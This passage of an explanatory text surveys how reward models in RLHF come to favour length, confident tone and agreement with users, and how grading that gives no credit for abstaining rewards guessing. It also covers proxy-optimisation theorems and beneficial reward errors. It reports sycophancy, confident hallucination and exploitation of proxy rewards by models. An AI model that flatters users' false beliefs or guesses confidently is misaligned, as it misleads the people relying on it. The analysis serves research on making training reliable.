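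An accurate model can help an observer identify an agent's goal from its behaviour, a task known as inverse reinforcement learning. Richens and colleagues note that the observer can fully determine the reward only if they know the optimal policy in several environments. The candidate goals must also require different actions in those environments, and they never do in the original CoinRun training levels.

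## Rewards that favour the wrong feature

In CoinRun, the agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. For a language model that answers questions, developers often have no correct reward, because no program can measure how helpful an answer is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the people who compare the answers favour something other than quality, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will reward it too.

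### Fitting scores to comparisons

A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between two scores into the probability that the rater picks answer A over answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Training minimises the average of log(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))). This is the logistic loss again, with the difference in scores as the margin.

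Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and let g be the longer answer's score minus the shorter one's. The average loss is 0.6·log(1 + exp(−g)) + 0.4·log(1 + exp(g)), which is lowest when the predicted probability that raters choose the longer answer is also 0.6. That gives g = log(0.6/0.4) = log 1.5, or about 0.405. Collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of this number more precise.

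A reward model can also learn to reward length when raters do not care about it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that annotators are told to choose the more informative answer, which usually has more words. Length is highly available, so the reward model may reward it instead of informativeness, much as a bird classifier uses the scenery instead of the bird. This differs from the 60% example, where the reward model learns the raters' preferences correctly and the problem is in the preferences themselves.

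Rewards can favour agreement with the user because raters like answers that support the user, or because they share the user's mistake. Rewards can also favour a confident tone, which raters may like in itself or which may accompany correct answers often enough to predict the raters' choices.

### How a small preference grows

RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus a coefficient β times the drift from the starting model. The drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over the trained model's own answers. Here π is the probability of an answer under the trained model, and π₀ is its probability under the starting model.

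With only two possible answers, let p be the probability of the longer one and p₀ its starting value. Training maximises

p·g − β·[p·log(p/p₀) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))].

Setting the derivative to zero gives

log(p/(1 − p)) = log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + g/β.

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(g/β). With g = log 1.5 and β = 0.1, the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that gave each answer half the time before training now gives the longer one 98% of the time.

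| Raters who choose the longer answer | Model's share of longer answers, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% |

If a model starts out equally likely to choose either of two options, training with a penalty strength of β = 1 makes it choose each as often as raters prefer it. With a weaker penalty, it chooses the option raters slightly prefer almost every time.

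A length bias does the most harm on questions where raters can hardly tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose the effects of length and quality on the score add. If raters recognise the better of two equally long answers only 55% of the time, better quality adds log(0.55/0.45) = 0.2 to an answer's score, which is less than greater length adds. With β = 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of a longer but worse answer by about 7.8. If raters recognise the better answer 90% of the time, training divides those odds by about 60 million.

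These figures are for the exact optimum of the objective. Real training stops before reaching it, so the figures show the direction of the effect and how large it could be.

### When rater bias becomes sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this kind of training increases it. For a prompt that contains a false belief, agreement with that belief is higher at the optimum than in the starting model exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher over the starting model's agreeing answers than over its correcting ones.

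When β is large, optimisation is weak and the condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards. Shapira and colleagues trace this comparison back to how raters choose between pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. If the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the raters' choices, the reward favours agreement on average exactly when the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, averaged over these pairs, are positive.

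A majority preference for agreement is not enough to satisfy this condition. Suppose the starting model has ten equally likely ways to agree and one way to correct. Raters prefer each of nine agreeing answers to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so bad that they prefer the correction 99% of the time. Overall, they choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. But the average log-odds of preferring agreement is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 = −0.095, so very weak optimisation makes the model agree slightly less.

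Stronger optimisation reverses this. At β = 0.1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of about 52, because training makes the one terrible answer very rare and the other nine more likely. The rater condition is therefore reliable only for the first small step away from the starting model, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a few high-scoring answers can change the direction of the effect later in training.

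Researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions where the user either made a mistaken suggestion or challenged a first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

They then tested whether this predicts behaviour under best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Only the ranking matters, so even a tiny difference in score can decide which answer is kept. If 20% of samples agree with the user and every agreeing answer scores slightly higher than every correction, the best of 16 will agree with the user 97% of the time. In the experiment, raising N increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and reduced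 it on the others. They had sorted the prompts using answers from a different model, so the prediction did not depend on one model's phrasing.

So on most prompts, optimisation pushed towards the truth. The experiment also measured reward models rather than raters, so it is better evidence for the second half of the causal chain than for the first. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person shares the mistake, but they did not test this.

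They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. If there is one agreeing answer and one correcting answer, the amount is the difference between their scores. Applying the correction requires a detector for answers that endorse false beliefs, and a model may learn to exploit the detector's errors during training.

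### Biases in recent reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and many now select their comparison data to avoid it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models. Four were near the top of a standard ranking, and the fifth was an older model based on the DeBERTa language model.

The length test used three answers to each of many school mathematics problems: a correct one and an incorrect one, both averaging under 200 words, and a correct one padded to an average of 477 words. A reward model that judged only correctness would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often with or without padding. DeBERTa did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and often scored a short incorrect answer above a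 long correct one, apparently because the effort to remove a preference for length had gone too far.

The bias towards confidence was more uniform. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy at ranking it above wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%. Among wrong answers, all five models ranked direct ones above hedged ones, although a hedged mistake does less harm.

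To measure agreement, Fein and colleagues took only the questions on which the reward model ranked the correct answer first, then added the user's suggestion to the prompt.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
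| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The best of these models still changed its ranking to suit a mistaken user in nearly a quarter of cases.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove each bias without retraining. For length, they took the difference between the average last-layer activations for padded and concise answers as the direction that encodes length. They then removed the component along it from every new activation before computing the final score. In DeBERTa, this reduced the correlation between length and reward on a separate test set from 0.61 to 0.07. Similar corrections reduced the penalty on hedged answers. Average accuracy at ranking good answers above bad ones stayed between 69.3% and 70.1%.

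The method failed for agreement with users. Whenever it reduced agreement with users who were wrong, it also reduced agreement with users who were right or had some other drawback. One reason may be that users are often right, so a reward model that ignored their suggestions completely would lose information. Length and hedging are easier to separate from correctness because the same answer can be short or long, hedged or not.

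### Pressure that moves to another feature

Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a recent reward model and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in the answer. They did four training runs for each of three values of λ.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
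|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their pre-RLHF levels, so the penalty caused the decline. Lamparth and colleagues explain that dropping hedges makes an answer both shorter and more confident.

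Removing a reward for length can make a model's answers more confident, even if the reward for confidence stays the same. Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed among the starting model's answers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ. If the reward is a·(length) + c·(confidence), the optimal model's average confidence rises by (c + ρa)/β. Take a = 0.2, c = 0.1 and β = 0.1. If longer answers tend to be less confident, with ρ = −0.3, confidence rises by 0.4 standard deviations. Setting a to zero increases the rise to 1.0, because the reward for length had favoured less confident answers. If ρ is +0.3, setting a to zero instead reduces the rise from 1.6 to 1.0.

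The effect of a correction therefore depends on the model under training as well as on the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting models for which the same correction to the same reward model gives four results: a clean success, a success that also shifts another bias, a substitution and an overcorrection. All four cases get identical scores on any fixed test set of answers, even if the testers know the true reward of each answer. To distinguish them, developers have to train a model on the corrected reward, or use that reward to select answers, and then measure both true quality and the other biases in the resulting answers.

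A survey of 30 published works on reducing such biases found that none reported all of this. Twelve showed a gain in quality on the optimised model's own answers but did not track the other features. On a fixed test set, one published correction cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across answers to all prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, four leading reward models had a negative correlation after the correction, and in three of them it was stronger than the original correlation. The second measure matters more because training compares answers to the same prompt.

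The training experiment is a severe test of a length penalty because its reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, was already overcorrected for length, according to Fein and colleagues, and the penalty pushed it further in the same direction. Shorter answers also leave a model less room to work out a fact, so brevity itself may explain part of the fall in trivia accuracy. A separate analysis of 14,375 answers from eight models found that answers that sided with the user were about 125 characters shorter, yet sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment, so a correlation between two features does not guarantee that a model will substitute one for the other.

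### Causal reward models

Correcting biases one at a time also requires someone to notice each of them first. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, propose a reward model, CausalRM, that tries to separate relevant from irrelevant features without a list. It has four parts:

1. An encoder splits the language model's representation of an answer into two parts, one meant to hold the causes of human preference and the other everything else.
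2. The reward depends only on the first part. A penalty limits how much information this part can carry.
3. An adversary tries to predict the raters' choices from the second part, and the encoder learns to make the adversary fail.
4. A decoder has to reconstruct the original representation from both parts together, which stops the encoder from discarding information.

To test it, they planted a shortcut in a set of human comparisons by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They then trained reward models on this data. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in chosen and rejected answers. They compared CausalRM with a standard reward model, with GoalRM, which learns representations by contrasting preferred and rejected answers, and with InfoRM, which limits information but does not split it. In a separate experiment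 on mathematics, they trained language models with each type of reward model.

| Reward model | Accuracy with the planted phrase | Change from clean training | Correct maths answers after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2% | −11.4 points | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 62.2% | −8.9 points | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.8% | −4.0 points | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | −1.7 points | 74.0% |

Before RLHF, the language model answered 66.9% of the mathematics questions correctly. CausalRM's rewards were almost independent of solution length, while the other reward models gave lower scores to longer solutions.

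These are useful gains, but the causal argument does not fully explain them. When only one of two answers carries the planted phrase, it is the chosen answer 16 times out of 17. The phrase therefore predicts the training labels very well, and an encoder that kept everything predictive in the first part would keep the phrase too. InfoRM's smaller loss suggests that limiting information produced much of the gain. But InfoRM also produced by far the worst language model in the mathematics experiment, so resistance to a planted phrase poorly predicts how training will turn out.

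The word "causal" here refers to the causes of the raters' choices. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, length is one of those causes, and a perfect causal model of their choices would still reward it. The method suits the other kind of length bias, in which the reward model uses length as a stand-in for information that raters value. To remove a preference that raters actually have, someone has to decide, independently of the raters' choices, that the preference is a mistake. Li, Cheng and colleagues' method allows for such a decision, since it minimises the information that the reward model's judgements carry about a named feature. However, like other corrections of named features, it risks substitution.

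### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers don't need raters when a program can check the answer. Even then, a reward that grades every answer accurately can favour the wrong behaviour. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models keep stating falsehoods confidently because most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

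If a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the rest. A second model gives the same 60 answers and guesses on the other 40, with a 10% chance of being right each time. The second model scores 64 on average instead of 60, but it also gives an average of 36 wrong answers, while the first gives none. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA and other widely cited tests that grade this way.

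Subtracting points for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer loses c points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − c(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above c/(1 + c). Guessing is therefore worthwhile above 50% confidence with a penalty of 1, and above 75% with a penalty of 3. With a penalty of 1, the model that guesses would score 64 − 36 = 28 and the one that declines would still score 60.

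Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to pretraining rather than to grading. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate text that contains many facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. They prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any later training. They use grading to explain why later training does not teach the model to admit that it does not know, and they base this explanation on an argument about incentives, not an experiment.

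Models differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, the firm calculates the share that it answered wrongly instead of declining. In September 2026 this rate was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort.

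The rate excludes the questions that a model gets right, so it does not measure how often users get a false answer. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest gives false answers to 20% of all questions, the same share as a model that answers only 20% correctly and guesses on a quarter of the rest. A low rate also does not imply that a model knows much. On Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, a small model called MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest rate, 1%.

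The fall from 92% to 51% came with no loss of accuracy, so a developer can make a strong model guess much less without reducing its knowledge. But the two figures are not enough to identify which part of training made the difference. The models may differ in their data and instructions as well as their rewards, and some wrong answers are not guesses, because the model may assign a high probability to something false. To test Kalai and colleagues' explanation directly, researchers could train copies of one model on the same questions and vary only the penalty for a wrong answer.

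### Proxies that leave something out

A test that counts only correct answers gives no credit for admitting ignorance, so a model that maximises its score never does so. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this pattern in general. The paper assumes that people want more of each of L attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs. A machine maximises a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes.

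Their first theorem is that if the machine's optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could raise its score by reducing one of those attributes and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose none can fall below zero, and the system starts with revenue and quality at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. If the proxy is revenue plus quality, optimising it first raises the total to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. Further optimisation raises the proxy but lowers the total. At the proxy's maximum,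 revenue and quality are each 7.07, the other two are zero, and the total is 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which this always happens. The feasible states with at least a given level of true value must form a compact set, which roughly means that no attribute can grow or shrink forever while true value stays at or above that level. The condition holds if and only if optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any chosen level, provided that an attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough.

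In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because of the proviso. Suppose true value is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, neither can be negative, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. Compactness holds. Maximising happiness alone leaves x at about 4.25 and y at zero, so true value ends at about 4.25. That is a fall from 6 if we began with 3 of each, but a rise from 4 if we began with 2 of each, because beauty had little room to fall.

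The condition is too strong because it excludes any measure of value that has a lower limit. For example, passing x + y through an S-shaped function that never goes below zero would violate the compactness condition, but the ranking of states would not change, and starting with x and y both at 3 would still lead to a worse state.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute missing from the proxy is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Together with the first theorem, this condition implies that optimising the proxy eventually leaves us worse off than doing nothing. It also correctly distinguishes the two starting points in the example, since it holds for the start at 3 and fails for the start at 2.

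The new condition, that losing the missing attribute would be worse than the status quo, assumes much of the conclusion. Its advantage is that people can sometimes judge whether it holds. For example, a company can consider whether any amount of revenue would make up for completely losing its users' trust, but it would find it very hard to check whether a set is compact.

Both results describe where optimisation ends but not how quickly it gets there. The drift penalty in RLHF stops a model well before that point, and a proxy can be useful until then. Neth suggests stopping whenever things appear to get worse and then looking for a better proxy. This doesn't require measuring true value exactly, but someone still has to notice the decline.

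### Reward errors that do no harm

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some differences between the reward and the intended target have no effect on training and that others help. They study the path that the policy gradient takes, whereas the formula for the optimum under a drift penalty gives only the endpoint.

In their simplest setting, each answer y has its own adjustable score, or logit, and the answer's probability rises with it. The logit grows at the rate

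π(y)·(r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the current probability of the answer and V is the model's current average reward. Two kinds of harmless error follow. An answer whose reward is below the average loses ground whether its reward is slightly or greatly too low. And if an answer is very unlikely, an error in its reward hardly affects training, because π(y) multiplies everything.

An error in the reward can help when it lowers the reward of a mediocre answer. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The mediocre answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 and the best answer's at 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, so the mediocre answer soon has most of the probability. The average reward is then close to 0.8, and the best answer's logit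 grows very slowly because its small advantage is multiplied by a tiny probability.

If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, only the best answer scores above average, and the model moves towards it directly. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. By the same mechanism, a bad answer wrongly given a middling reward can stall training for a long time, even though it never becomes the highest-scoring answer.

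The proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a very simple model, so the researchers also looked for the effect in practice. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and used another reward model as the ground truth. Reward models are usually judged by how often they rank the better answer first. The researchers adjusted this measure to ignore mistakes about answers that score below the language model's current average. The adjusted measure was usually better at predicting which reward models would produce good language models, but its correlation with the results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

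They also trained a language model to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave one point only if the response followed both. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, the half-point reward could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. In some other cases with an equally large difference, only the half-point reward worked.
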